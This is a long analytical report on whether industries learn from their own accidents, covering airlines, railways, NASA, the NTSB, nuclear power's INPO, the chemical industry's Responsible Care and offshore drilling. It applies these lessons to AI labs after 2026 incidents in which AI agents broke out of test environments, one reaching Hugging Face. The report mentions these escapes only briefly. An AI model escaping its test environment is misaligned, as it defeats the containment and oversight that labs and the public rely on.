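Having had more accidents helped the airlines only slightly. Each extra recent event was associated with a drop of about 0.04 events per 100,000 departures, or 1% of the average rate. The variety of causes seemed to matter far more. Airlines whose causes were one standard deviation more varied across accidents later had about 1.7 fewer events per 100,000 departures. The two effects are hard to separate completely because airlines with more accidents have usually had more kinds of accident.

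An airline executive gave Haunschild and Sullivan an example of why variety might help. One of the airline's pilots took off without de-icing the plane, and ice caused an accident. Within a year, a maintenance crew forgot to replace some engine covers, and both engines lost oil in flight. When the airline examined the two events together, it saw that the pilot and the crew had both been hurrying because the company put so much weight on leaving on time. Separately, each event looks like individual carelessness. Airlines learned much less from repeating the same mistake. Those that had already made a particular type of error made no fewer errors of that type later, except in accidents with a single cause.

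This partly supports the favourable view of OpenAI, because the Hugging Face incident had several different causes and so offered more to learn from than a simple fault would have. But the 12 largest airlines did not measurably benefit from the variety of their own accidents. They improved as the whole industry gained experience.

Railways also learned from each other. *Aspiration Performance and Railroads' Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes* (Dahlin and Baum, 2007) studied accident costs at the largest US freight railways from 1975 to 2001. When a railway's accident rate moved away from the level it aimed for, the railway benefited less from its own experience and more from that of other railways. *My Accident or Yours* (Dahlin and Baum, 2025), a later study of the industry, concluded that failures are "too important to leave for organizations to learn from on their own".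 It found that railways learned more from others' accidents than from their own, and that much of that learning came through outside investigators' recommendations and through regulation.

The best evidence for learning from one's own failures comes from rocket launches. *Failing to Learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) found that launch organisations learned more from failures than from successes. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, the data covered more than 4,600 launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. Organisations that had failed before were less likely to have a launch fail than those with no failures on record. After a year, they retained an estimated 89% of what they had learned from a failure but only 34% of what they had learned from a success.

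Organisations learned poorly from near misses, however. In 2002 the space shuttle Atlantis lost insulating foam during launch but completed its mission, and NASA investigated very little. The following year, foam from the shuttle Columbia led to the destruction of the spacecraft and the deaths of its seven crew members, and a full investigation led to 29 recommended changes. The alert that OpenAI's staff misjudged in June was a similar warning, because the agents had not yet harmed anyone outside the company.

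### Some of the learning may be an illusion

Part of this evidence may come from a flaw in the statistics. Many studies relate the chance of failure to running totals of past successes and past failures. In any series of events, even a random one, the total of successes rises between one failure and the next, and researchers who use the standard equation can mistake this pattern for learning.

*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* uses randomly generated data to demonstrate the problem. Each attempt had a 1% chance of failure regardless of what had come before, yet the standard method still tended to show strong learning from failure. The article then applies the method to US liver transplants, where it again seemed to show learning, but only about half as much as in the random data.

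A more direct test used data on about 111,600 transplants to check whether a death within a day of surgery made the next transplant at the same hospital safer. If anything, the next patient's risk of dying within a day was higher, by 0.74 percentage points compared with a normal risk of about 1%, although the margin of error was wide.

The article lists the airline study, the 2007 railway study and the launch study among those with similar methods. It doesn't claim to refute them, since their other controls may reduce the problem. The main airline result looks less exposed to the problem than the others because it concerns the variety of causes and Haunschild and Sullivan counted only the previous three years of accidents. Still, it isn't settled that failure makes a company safer.

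### What gets in the way

Companies often stop investigating once they have found someone to blame. *Opportunity, motivation and ability to learn from failures and errors* (Dahlin, Chuang and Roulet, 2018), a review of the field, cites a re-examination of industrial accidents. The original inquiries had blamed operators for 70% to 80% of the accidents, but the re-examination put the figure at 30% to 40%. Blaming an individual is convenient because the problem seems to go away once the company has dismissed or retrained that person.

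A configuration error, like those Anthropic and Meta reported, can serve the same purpose for an AI lab. That account may be accurate, but it doesn't explain why nobody at either lab confirmed that the test environment was sealed before the test began.

People also find it easier to see what others did wrong. Dahlin and colleagues describe a study in which heart surgeons improved more after their own successes than after their own failures, but did learn from other surgeons' failures. The reviewers suggest that surgeons blame their own failures on things they couldn't control and other surgeons' failures on what those surgeons did. The study is open to the same statistical doubt as the others. If it is right and labs behave like surgeons, OpenAI's competitors may learn more from its technical report than OpenAI does.

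A company can also learn one lesson at the expense of others. *Driven to Distraction* (Park, Lehman and Ramanujam, 2023) analysed accident reports that US natural gas pipeline operators filed between 2002 and 2012. After failures caused by human error, operators had fewer failures of that kind but more from other causes. The researchers attribute this to organisations' limited attention, too much of which goes to human error. Similarly, a lab that assigns its best engineers to monitoring could neglect the security of its test environments.

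Fear of punishment also makes it harder to learn from accidents, because staff who expect blame don't report mistakes. Dahlin and colleagues contrast transport with hospitals, where under-reporting is common. Over about 25 years, the risk of dying in a car accident fell by 50% and the risk of train accidents fell by 70%, while the recorded risk of dying from a hospital error rose by 350%. New definitions and better measurement explain part of that rise. Researchers dispute the figures but agree that hospitals improved little if at all.

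Companies also have legal reasons to keep quiet. A frank internal report can become evidence against the company that wrote it, so lawyers have an interest in what goes into it and who sees it.

### Attention fades

Even a company that responds well to an accident may not sustain that response. *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler, 2015) developed a theory from NASA's two shuttle disasters, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, and tested it on drug companies. According to UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016), 48 of the 146 companies had a serious drug error between 1997 and 2004, such as having to withdraw a drug for safety reasons or add a prominent warning to its label.

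After a serious error, companies applied for fewer patents, did more drug testing and published more articles connected to new clinical trials. The caution then wore off and they returned to developing new products, which led to further errors. Polidoro said that no data point in the sample showed a company focusing equally on safety and its other goals. The researchers attribute the forgetting to factors including staff turnover, new executives, impatient investors and complacency after a long period without errors.

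These measures track the companies' attention, so they don't directly show how many patients were harmed. They do suggest that a company that has just had a serious accident will probably be careful for a while, whether or not it has changed permanently. The labs' response in the autumn of 2026, with new monitors and a two-week pause within weeks of the break-in, is what this theory would predict from almost any company. A harder test will come when the engineers who handled the incident have moved on and a competitor has released a better model.

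### Investigation by an outside body

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) avoids several of these problems because it doesn't run the planes or trains it investigates. It is an independent federal agency that Congress has charged with investigating every civil aviation accident in the country and significant accidents in other kinds of transport (NTSB, 2022). It establishes the probable cause of an accident but does not decide who is legally at fault, and federal law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. Companies involved in an accident contribute technical knowledge, but the NTSB decides what to investigate and writes the conclusions. METR and Redwood Research, by contrast, could examine only the seven days that OpenAI chose.

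One derailment shows how an outside investigation can go further than an internal one. Carrier Management (2026) describes an accident on track owned by BNSF Railway in which three passengers died and 49 people were injured. The NTSB found worn rail and other defects, which BNSF's inspector had probably missed because of his workload. An internal inquiry might have stopped at the inspector or the rail. The NTSB also criticised the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates railways, for having no rules on track replacement or inspectors' workloads, even though the NTSB had repeatedly recommended both after earlier accidents.

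The board that investigated the Columbia disaster also looked beyond the immediate cause. It concluded that NASA's culture "had as much to do with this accident as the foam" (quoted in Jones, Frank and colleagues, *Self evaluation tool*).

NTSB recommendations also reach beyond the company that had the accident. After a trainee at the railway CSX died in a fall, the board made two recommendations to the Federal Railroad Administration, two to CSX and one to all the largest freight railways, according to its *CSX Trainee's Fatal Fall Highlights Gaps in Rail Industry Safety, Training*. The board published its report and the supporting evidence. This process also produces a standard after an accident, but the company that failed doesn't choose what the standard covers.

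The model's weakness is that the NTSB can only make recommendations. An FRA spokesperson said the agency had 102 open recommendations from the board, some dating back to 1998. A journalism centre counted only five of 81 recommendations that the FRA had acted on, according to *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026). An independent investigator for AI could produce excellent reports and still change little if no regulator or standards body had to respond to them.

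Near misses need a separate reporting system because most are too minor for a full investigation. NASA runs such systems for aviation and rail as an independent third party, and the aviation one has inspired similar programmes in more than a dozen countries (Kelley, 2025). OpenAI's June alert would have suited this kind of system well. If OpenAI had reported it to an outside body, someone with no stake in finishing the test could have seen it before the agents reached Hugging Face.

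### What this means for a lab's standards

A company that writes a standard after its own accident will know that accident in detail, and its standard may be detailed about the same things. OpenAI's new rules, for example, are far more exact about monitoring than about alignment. That precision is useful to other labs, but it also reflects the part of the problem OpenAI has had to think hardest about, and another lab's next accident may have a different cause.

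Comparing several labs' accidents would give a wider view, as it did for the airline when it compared its two accidents. Monitoring might have caught all of the 2026 break-ins, but someone drafting standards from the whole set would probably also have written the missing one for test environments.

### What is different about AI

Airlines fly the same types of aircraft for decades, so a lesson about an engine stays useful for a long time. AI models change within months. OpenAI already had early test results for Astra less than a month after the break-in. A rule fitted to the behaviour of GPT-5.6 Sol may not suit its successors, as Pachocki's warning about reading models' reasoning suggests. Rules about people, such as who has the authority to stop a test, should last longer because they are needed whichever model is running.

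Learning is also much harder to measure at AI labs than at airlines. The airline study used 15 years of accident records and the number of flights each airline had made. The labs have disclosed a handful of break-ins and don't routinely publish how many tests they run. Anthropic's first review came closest to providing a rate, because the company disclosed how many test runs it had searched. Without regular figures like that, outsiders can't tell whether a lab that reports fewer incidents next year has become safer or has run fewer dangerous tests.

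Labs have one advantage over airlines, which can't repeat a crash to see whether a repair would have prevented it. A lab can give a new model the same tasks in a properly sealed environment and compare the results. If it let outside investigators choose some of the tasks, they could also look for failures the lab hadn't thought of.

The pace of development would also be a problem for an AI version of the NTSB, because major transport investigations often take more than a year, and a lab could replace the model involved several times in that period. The NTSB usually publishes preliminary facts within weeks and its conclusions much later. An AI investigator could do the same, but it would need access to the logs from the first days, before the lab had decided which events were part of the incident.

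## Did the US nuclear industry's own standards work after Three Mile Island?

On 28 March 1979, the core of a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted. President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, to investigate. The Kemeny Commission wanted strict federal standards, but it addressed its first recommendation to the industry, which "must also set and police its own standards of excellence". In December, two months after the commission reported, the utilities that owned nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) for that purpose.

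The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the usual example of an industry writing good rules after its own accident. American nuclear plants did become safer, and INPO probably deserves part of the credit. But its best-known success, at the Peach Bottom plant, depended on whistleblowers and a federal regulator. Frontier labs also lack some of the conditions that helped INPO.

### Why the utilities policed each other

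In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the first in-depth account of how the industry changed after Three Mile Island, Rees reports that industry officials remembered each utility before the accident as an "island unto itself". The owners learned from the accident that the public would not distinguish between a careful utility and a careless one. An accident at any plant threatened all of them, so each had a stake in how the others ran their reactors.

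To see how this changes a company's incentives, suppose 26 utilities each have a 1% chance of a serious accident in a given year. The chance that at least one of them has an accident is 1 − 0.99²⁶, or about 23%. A utility that halves its own risk lowers that figure only to 22.6%. If any accident would ruin everyone, the utility gains more by making the other 25 safer. But because its own risk adds so little to the total, each utility is also tempted to save money and rely on the others, so the owners needed some way to check on one another.

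Shared danger can also give companies a reason to hide things. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging facts about both companies started to come out. According to Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), the case then settled abruptly under pressure from other plant owners.

Trout also notes that the utilities shared some financial risk before the accident. A 1975 change to federal law required every operator to help pay for a major accident at any plant, but only after it happened. The operators did not set up an effective body to police themselves until after Three Mile Island.

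### How INPO works

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling (2011) described INPO in *Changing Business as Usual* when it was considering a similar body for oil drilling. At the time, 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years.

An INPO inspection team has about 20 members. A third are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest are staff from other utilities who join for that one inspection. They spend two weeks studying data from the plant and two weeks on site, where they watch people work and test operators in a simulator. Writing and reviewing the report takes another week or two. INPO discourages box-ticking and doesn't write its reports as checklists. The plant has to reply with a plan for fixing each problem, and the visiting staff take ideas back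 to their own utilities. INPO also shares useful lessons with the whole industry on a private website, after removing the plant's name.

INPO then grades the site from 1 (best) to 5. It reveals the grades at an annual conference, where its president shows the utilities' chief executives every site's grade in a private room. About 40% of sites get a 1, another 40% to 50% get a 2, and most of the rest get a 3 or 4. A chief executive whose plant has a 4 must immediately explain it to the others. A 5 means the plant should shut down, though no site had received one since the late 1980s. At the dinner afterwards, INPO congratulates only the plants with a 1.

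The grades also affect what a utility pays for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which the utilities own jointly, covers damage to their plants and charges less for sites with good grades. A utility that left INPO, which none had ever tried to do, would have to show NEIL that it had arranged equally good oversight, and would probably lose its cover.

INPO is self-regulation in the full sense, because the utilities pay for it and their executives run it. One edition of the US government's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* lists a member-elected board of 12 chief executives and two company presidents. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, also inspects plants itself and can shut a plant or revoke its licence. INPO meets the NRC four times a year and tells it about serious problems at particular plants.

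Staffing is one reason to have both a government regulator and INPO. Government agencies struggle to match industry salaries, while INPO sets its pay to compete with the utilities. Its budget was $99 million in 2010. In January 2026 it had 300 staff and about 60 people on loan, according to *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026).

INPO did not have this authority from the start. Some members challenged it during its first five years, according to a presentation published by CSIS, a Washington think tank. A review by senior executives then gave it more power.

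### What happened at Peach Bottom

The standard example of INPO disciplining a member is its action against Philadelphia Electric over the company's two reactors at Peach Bottom, Pennsylvania. Much of the story comes from a letter INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the company's board on 11 January 1988, which the company's president forwarded to the NRC later that month (Austin 1988).

As early as December 1984, INPO's inspectors found that performance was declining, and they told the company's two top executives that managers were unwilling to confront poor work. A year later Pate wrote to the chief executive that "standards of performance at the station are unacceptably low", and INPO gave the plant a 5, its lowest grade. In April 1986 INPO sent a follow-up team, and Pate met both executives privately. The NRC criticised the plant's management in June, and INPO raised the grade to 4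 in the autumn. The reactors kept running throughout, so in those years even INPO's lowest grade did not shut a plant.

In late 1986 the company assigned six contract engineers from General Electric to the control-room shifts to make the operators more professional. The engineers reported the operators' conduct to managers, who did not fix it, and then went to the NRC. The agency confirmed information early in its investigation and ordered both reactors to shut down on 31 March 1987, according to Stello's *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (1988). Witnesses described video games, rubber-band fights and one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep. *Changing Business as Usual* says INPO's warnings prompted the shutdown, but Pate wrote in his own letter that the engineers "blew the whistle".

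INPO had more influence on what happened next. Philadelphia Electric blamed the problem on bad operators at one plant. At the company's request, INPO had formed an industry panel, which told the company's executives that they were responsible too. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987), the NRC's chairman also rebuked the executives in September, and his spokesman called it the strongest tongue-lashing he had heard the chairman give. Pate records that the chief operating officer later described the hearing as just one of the necessary hurdles.

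INPO inspected the plant again that month and gave it another 5. When the inspectors presented their findings, the chief executive asked why they were telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganised. In December the company refused to let INPO read its internal investigation. INPO had no legal power to demand it, and the company gave way only after Pate insisted that a safety organisation had a right to the facts.

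Pate wrote in his letter that the operators' behaviour was "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He said that the company had disciplined people at the plant but apparently nobody at headquarters, and that moving the same managers into new jobs would change little. He also arranged to ask the company to send copies to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. Austin resigned as president on 3 February, according to testimony by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert (2019), and other top executives lost their jobs.

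For three years INPO had correctly diagnosed the problem but could not make the company fix it. Its criticism had much more influence once the reactors were shut and the company needed permission to restart them. INPO could then press for a change of leadership, which a shutdown alone would not have achieved.

The case is also relevant to OpenAI's decision in June 2026 to let its test run continue. Philadelphia Electric reorganised, wrote improvement plans and added layers of oversight. Pate thought some of these measures made things worse because they blurred who was responsible. New escalation rules at a lab could have the same weakness if nobody senior is held responsible for ignoring them.

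### Did plants become safer?

By most available measures, the industry's standards worked. Over three decades, automatic emergency shutdowns, which happen when a reactor's safety systems detect a fault and stop it, became far less frequent. *Changing Business as Usual* also reports that the rate of radiation accidents fell to a sixth of its 1980s level. INPO told a Senate committee that 31 plants had earned its top grade in one year, more than in any previous year, even though it had raised the standard over time.

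INPO's own contribution is harder to measure. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled INPO's effects in 1998 and found that its work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. But every nuclear utility belongs to INPO, so there are no non-members to compare with. Stricter NRC regulation after the accident and the decades of experience gained by plant staff could also have improved performance.

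Utilities also had a commercial reason to improve. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, which a company could want to avoid whether or not its peers were watching. Some of the progress would therefore probably have happened without INPO. The top grades are weak evidence because INPO awards them itself and outsiders can't check them.

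People who work with INPO rate it highly. Ho Nieh, who chairs the NRC, told Camacho that its process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". He has an interest in saying so, because he has cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify plans for fewer NRC inspections.

### What the critics say

Every nuclear chief executive in the country knows the grades, but the public never sees them, not even people who live near a plant with a 4. Secrecy helps INPO get frank answers, since staff may admit more to a visiting engineer than to a reporter. But it also means the public has to trust INPO's judgement without seeing it. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has at times faulted both INPO and the NRC for inspecting some plants with too little rigour, and asked whether INPO can be impartial when the industry funds it.

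The most serious evidence for the critics came from Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio. In 2002 workers found that acid leaking from the cooling system had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid. Only a thin inner lining held back the hot, pressurised water. The corrosion had gone on for years while INPO and the NRC regularly inspected the plant. Congress's auditors, the GAO, used the title of their report to urge the NRC to resolve the issues "more aggressively and comprehensively". The report is reprinted in a 2004 U.S. Senate hearing record.

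Davis-Besse weakens the claim that an industry body and a regulator make up for each other's mistakes. Each can become less vigilant because it assumes the other is watching. INPO published *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture* in November 2004, so the industry was still writing down what a good safety culture required 25 years after Three Mile Island.

Known problems also went unfixed for years. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the watchdog group POGO, counted 76 high-priority safety improvements that had not been made across at least 62 plants. The NRC had considered some of the issues resolved since 1978. POGO aimed its criticism at the NRC, but INPO had by then been inspecting plants for well over a decade.

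INPO also depends on the threat of stricter government rules. Trout, drawing on work by Gunningham and Rees, reports the argument that utilities keep up their self-regulation partly because they fear such rules. The NRC already relies on INPO for much of the oversight of training, and now wants to inspect less because the industry polices itself well. If the argument is right, the industry may police itself less well when the NRC inspects less.

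### Could AI labs copy it?

Several writers have looked to nuclear power as a model for AI. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws four lessons from it for groups of AI companies. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes that labs agree in advance on how to respond together when prevention fails. Bhardwaj's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (October 2026) used Rees's phrase and described the largest AI firms as hostages of one another. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review, found that work on domestic safety regulation was generally optimistic about borrowing from nuclear power. SAFA's founders have instead modelled it on a body that oversees US brokers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards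 body* (2026).

Like the nuclear utilities, the frontier labs are few enough that their chief executives could easily meet in one room, as the 26 utility chiefs did. Getting newcomers to join is harder, and INPO is struggling with this too. By April 2026, only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers, according to Camacho. In July, TerraPower became the first advanced-reactor company to join INPO itself (Nuclear News, *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*, 2026). New AI companies can appear faster than new reactor companies, and an American body would have no power over labs in China.

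AI labs are only partly exposed to each other's failures. The think tank CNAS (2025) warned that a single large AI disaster could undermine public trust and stall innovation, and Trout makes a similar argument about the industry's reputation. The 2026 break-ins partly support this, because OpenAI's disclosure put every lab under suspicion. But a smaller scandal could also help a lab's competitors, because a company that stops trusting one AI provider can switch to another. A household in Philadelphia in 1987 could not switch electricity suppliers.

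Competition is the biggest difference between nuclear utilities and AI labs. When INPO began, utilities generally had their own territories, and state regulators controlled their prices. After the Peach Bottom shutdown, for instance, the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission (1987) considered whether Philadelphia Electric could charge customers for replacement power. A utility could lend its best engineers to another without losing business. But labs sell similar products to the same customers, and an inspector on loan from OpenAI would see methods at Anthropic that OpenAI would want. SAFA could rely more on its own staff instead, but it would then lose much of the exchange between companies that made INPO's inspections useful. A lab that slows down for safety also loses more if its rivals don't slow down. A RAND study of AI security found that competitive pressure raises doubts about whether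 self-regulation is enough.

No US agency licenses frontier models or has the routine power over training runs that the NRC has over reactors. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, argues that without outside assurance, the minimum level of safety depends on developers' promises. The experience at Peach Bottom suggests that, under those conditions, a lab could ignore its peers' warnings for years.

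Trout thinks insurance could supply some of the missing pressure. He proposes that the government require the major labs to insure against catastrophes, in a way that encourages them to form a mutual insurer like NEIL. Each lab would have a vote and would pay if another lab failed, so the labs would have a reason to inspect one another. He adds that the Frontier Model Forum, an existing industry group, has "a very long way to go" before it resembles INPO. Trout works for an AI insurance company, so he has a commercial interest in the idea. An AI insurer would also have very little data on catastrophic losses, whereas NEIL could set its prices using INPO's grades and decades of operating experience. Labs are unlikely to form such an insurer by themselves, so the plan still needs a government willing to require insurance.

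## What became of industry standards after Bhopal and Deepwater Horizon?

The nuclear utilities created a new organisation, INPO, to inspect their plants. After their own disasters, the chemical and offshore oil industries gave similar work to trade associations that also lobbied for them. The chemical industry's programme probably did little to reduce pollution, though it may have prevented some accidents. The effect of the oil industry's safety centre is harder to judge, partly because the government made safety management compulsory at about the same time.

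### What chemical companies promised

In December 1984, poisonous gas escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Another leak followed at the company's plant in Institute, West Virginia. Canadian chemical producers launched a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care in the mid-1980s, and by 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had adopted versions of it, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop.

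The American version began in 1989 under the Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) describes a reputation problem shared by the whole industry. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Industry polls found that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another unless they lived within a few miles of a plant, so the big companies could do little to restore trust by themselves. Sulphuric acid producers had founded the association in 1872 to protect themselves from harmful regulation.

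Every member had to adopt ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them, covering matters such as pollution, plant safety, emergency planning and the way customers handled chemicals. The codes listed what companies had to do but set no level of performance. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving a figure, so a company could have met it by using less paper in its offices. OpenAI's new alignment rules leave a similar gap.

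Companies also assessed themselves, each sending the association an annual report signed by its chief executive. Nash reports in *Industry Codes of Practice* (2002) that companies at first had no deadline for putting the codes into practice, and that only a consultant saw individual companies' results. The association could expel members who ignored the codes but never did. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law was part of the reason, because it limits how far competitors can punish each other for breaking a joint agreement.

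The association increased the pressure slowly. In 1996 it set a deadline of the end of 1999 and began naming slow companies to a committee of its board. Some companies reportedly resigned when the association pressed them to do more. In 2000 the board decided to rank all 191 members on parts of their performance and show them the ranking. INPO's private grades are similar, but the chemical industry took 11 years to get that far and had no equivalent of the NRC backing the programme.

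### Why weak companies might join

King and Lenox tested the programme with data on 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database to which plants must report their releases of certain chemicals. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of the most toxic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the least toxic. They then compared each plant's releases with those expected from a plant of its size in its branch of the industry.

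Companies were more likely to be members if their plants were dirtier than expected or if they operated in dirtier branches of the industry. This is called adverse selection, which means that a scheme attracts the least desirable participants.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose membership costs $0.5 million a year in fees. The good publicity from joining saves a clean company $1 million in protests and lawsuits, and saves a dirty one $3 million because it has more to fear. Following the codes would cost the clean company nothing extra, since it already does so, but would cost the dirty one $5 million. If someone checks compliance, the dirty company would lose $2.5 million by joining, so it stays out. If nobody checks, it can join, ignore the codes and gain $2.5 million, five times the clean company's gain.

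King and Lenox's data fit this explanation but don't prove it. Dirty companies also had the most to learn from other members, and members may have reported their releases more fully than nonmembers did. Large and well-known companies joined more often, probably because they had more to lose if the industry's reputation got worse. Companies that joined after 1990 were much like the existing members, so there was no later influx of polluters.

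The same incentive could affect a voluntary standards body for AI. A lab that expects an incident benefits more from a certificate of good conduct than a lab that doesn't, so the certificate means little unless someone checks the lab's conduct.

### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox found no evidence that joining helped. In one of their analyses, members improved more slowly than comparable non-members. In another, which controlled for lasting differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant. The second analysis was a weak test because few companies joined or left after 1990.

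They also compared the years before and after the programme began. Non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by only about 2. This may be because the programme led campaigners to focus on companies outside it, or because members had been cleaner at the start than their reports suggested and so had fewer easy improvements to make. Over the whole period, the industry's toxicity-weighted releases fell by nearly half, so a member could truthfully advertise a large reduction that it would probably have made anyway.

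Companies' reasons for joining make all of this research difficult. If a company joins because its plants are in trouble, the programme will look worse than it is. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) deals with this problem by using the fact that a company enrols all its plants at once. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining costs Dow less, and its Louisiana plant is enrolled too. The pressure in New Jersey should not affect pollution in Louisiana in any other way, so researchers can use it to separate the programme's effect from the Louisiana plant's own problems.

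Using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing almost four years of progress. If companies passed cleaner technology from one plant to another, the estimate would be biased, but probably in the programme's favour. The size of the increase is less certain than the lack of improvement, since the earlier draft, which covered fewer plants, found a rise of 7% to 9% in some analyses and no significant change in others.

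Membership in Responsible Care could make pollution worse through moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when protected from the consequences. A company that can defend itself against campaigners or lawyers by citing its membership has less reason to spend money on cleaner equipment.

### Did members have fewer accidents?

The same two researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found a more favourable result on safety in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), which studied 2,963 plants over the same years. They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a 69% reduction. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents.

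The larger estimate depends heavily on the statistical model. The researchers' presentation, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, counts accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. Members had more of these than non-members, at 1.59 per 100 plants a year compared with 1.12. The programme looks protective because the model estimates that members would have had 4.31 without it. The result was significant only at the lenient 10% level.

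The estimates are also inconsistent. The researchers ran a separate analysis of accidents related to the programme's codes or to failures such as leaks and explosions. It predicted 6.70 of these per 100 member plants without the programme, which is more than the 4.31 accidents of all kinds, a total that should include them. Membership may well have prevented some accidents, but the true number could be much closer to 0.66 than to 2.99.

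Accidents can become less frequent even if pollution doesn't fall. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran point out that accidents raise a company's own insurance and legal costs. Managers can also prevent many accidents by paying more attention, and the programme drew chief executives' attention to safety by making them sign reports and answer to other chief executives. But cutting pollution often requires new equipment, and a company may gain nothing from releasing less of a chemical that the law doesn't restrict.

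On this reasoning, AI labs are more likely to follow a voluntary standard when breaking it would hurt them directly. Break-ins embarrass a lab and expose it to lawsuits, so it has its own reasons to secure its test environments. A promise to develop new models more slowly is more like the pollution code, because it requires a large sacrifice from the lab and mostly benefits other people.

### What outside certification changed

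By 2002 the association had decided to reform the programme. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that its vice president answered Lenox's criticism by saying that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included outside verification. King and Lenox's research may have helped bring about the reform. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that credited the research with a direct role in improving the programme.

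From 2005 the association required every member to pass audits by accredited outside firms, at its headquarters and at some of its plants, and to renew its certificate every three years. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared the change in members' emissions after 2005 with the change at other plants over the same period. It covered 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions, even though the audits should have fixed the main weakness that King and Lenox had identified. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made a similar comparison at 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents.

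The most likely explanation is that the auditors checked the wrong thing. They confirmed that a company had a system for setting environmental goals and reviewing progress, but they didn't require any particular level of emissions. Nash describes the same limitation in an earlier, optional review, which could establish that a company had a written plan for chemical spills during transport, but not whether the plan would work. Similarly, an auditor could confirm that an AI lab has an escalation procedure without learning whether staff would stop a test when an alert came in.

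The timing may also have hidden some of the benefit of certification. About half the members had already been through the optional review by 2000. According to Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado's 2013 draft, regulations covered 75% of the programme's original activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988, so non-members had to do most of the same things. Serious accidents are also rare, so a modest improvement would be hard to detect even if certification worked.

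### An association that expelled members

Chemical distributors had their own trade association, which was much stricter. It launched its code in 1991 and suspended several members for missing the first self-assessment deadline in 1992. It expelled three in 1995 for refusing to send their environmental policies to an outside reviewer. After voting in 1998 to require on-site audits, it expelled nine more for refusing them.

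Nash attributes this strictness to the distributors' business partners. Responsible Care required chemical manufacturers to check their distributors, and each manufacturer sent its own auditors with its own questions. The distributors preferred a single audit that all the manufacturers would accept. A distributor that left the association could lose business, whereas a manufacturer that left Responsible Care mainly lost some good publicity and help with lobbying.

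No study in Nash's review measured whether the distributors' code made them safer, but the code does show that a trade association can enforce its rules if members need its approval to do business. Large customers could similarly influence AI labs by refusing to buy from any that failed an outside audit.

### Offshore drilling after Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, BP's Macondo well blew out beneath the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven workers died, and oil poured into the sea for nearly three months. Some of the warning signs concerned the workforce. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran report that in a survey of crew working for the rig's owner, Transocean, a few weeks before the blowout, about 46% said that some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations.

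Before Deepwater Horizon, the oil industry had already responded to another disaster with its own standards. In 1990, a year after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil in Alaska, the American Petroleum Institute (API) launched an environmental code called Strategies for Today's Environmental Partnership. API was the industry's main lobby and also wrote technical standards for drilling, many of which federal regulators adopted as rules.

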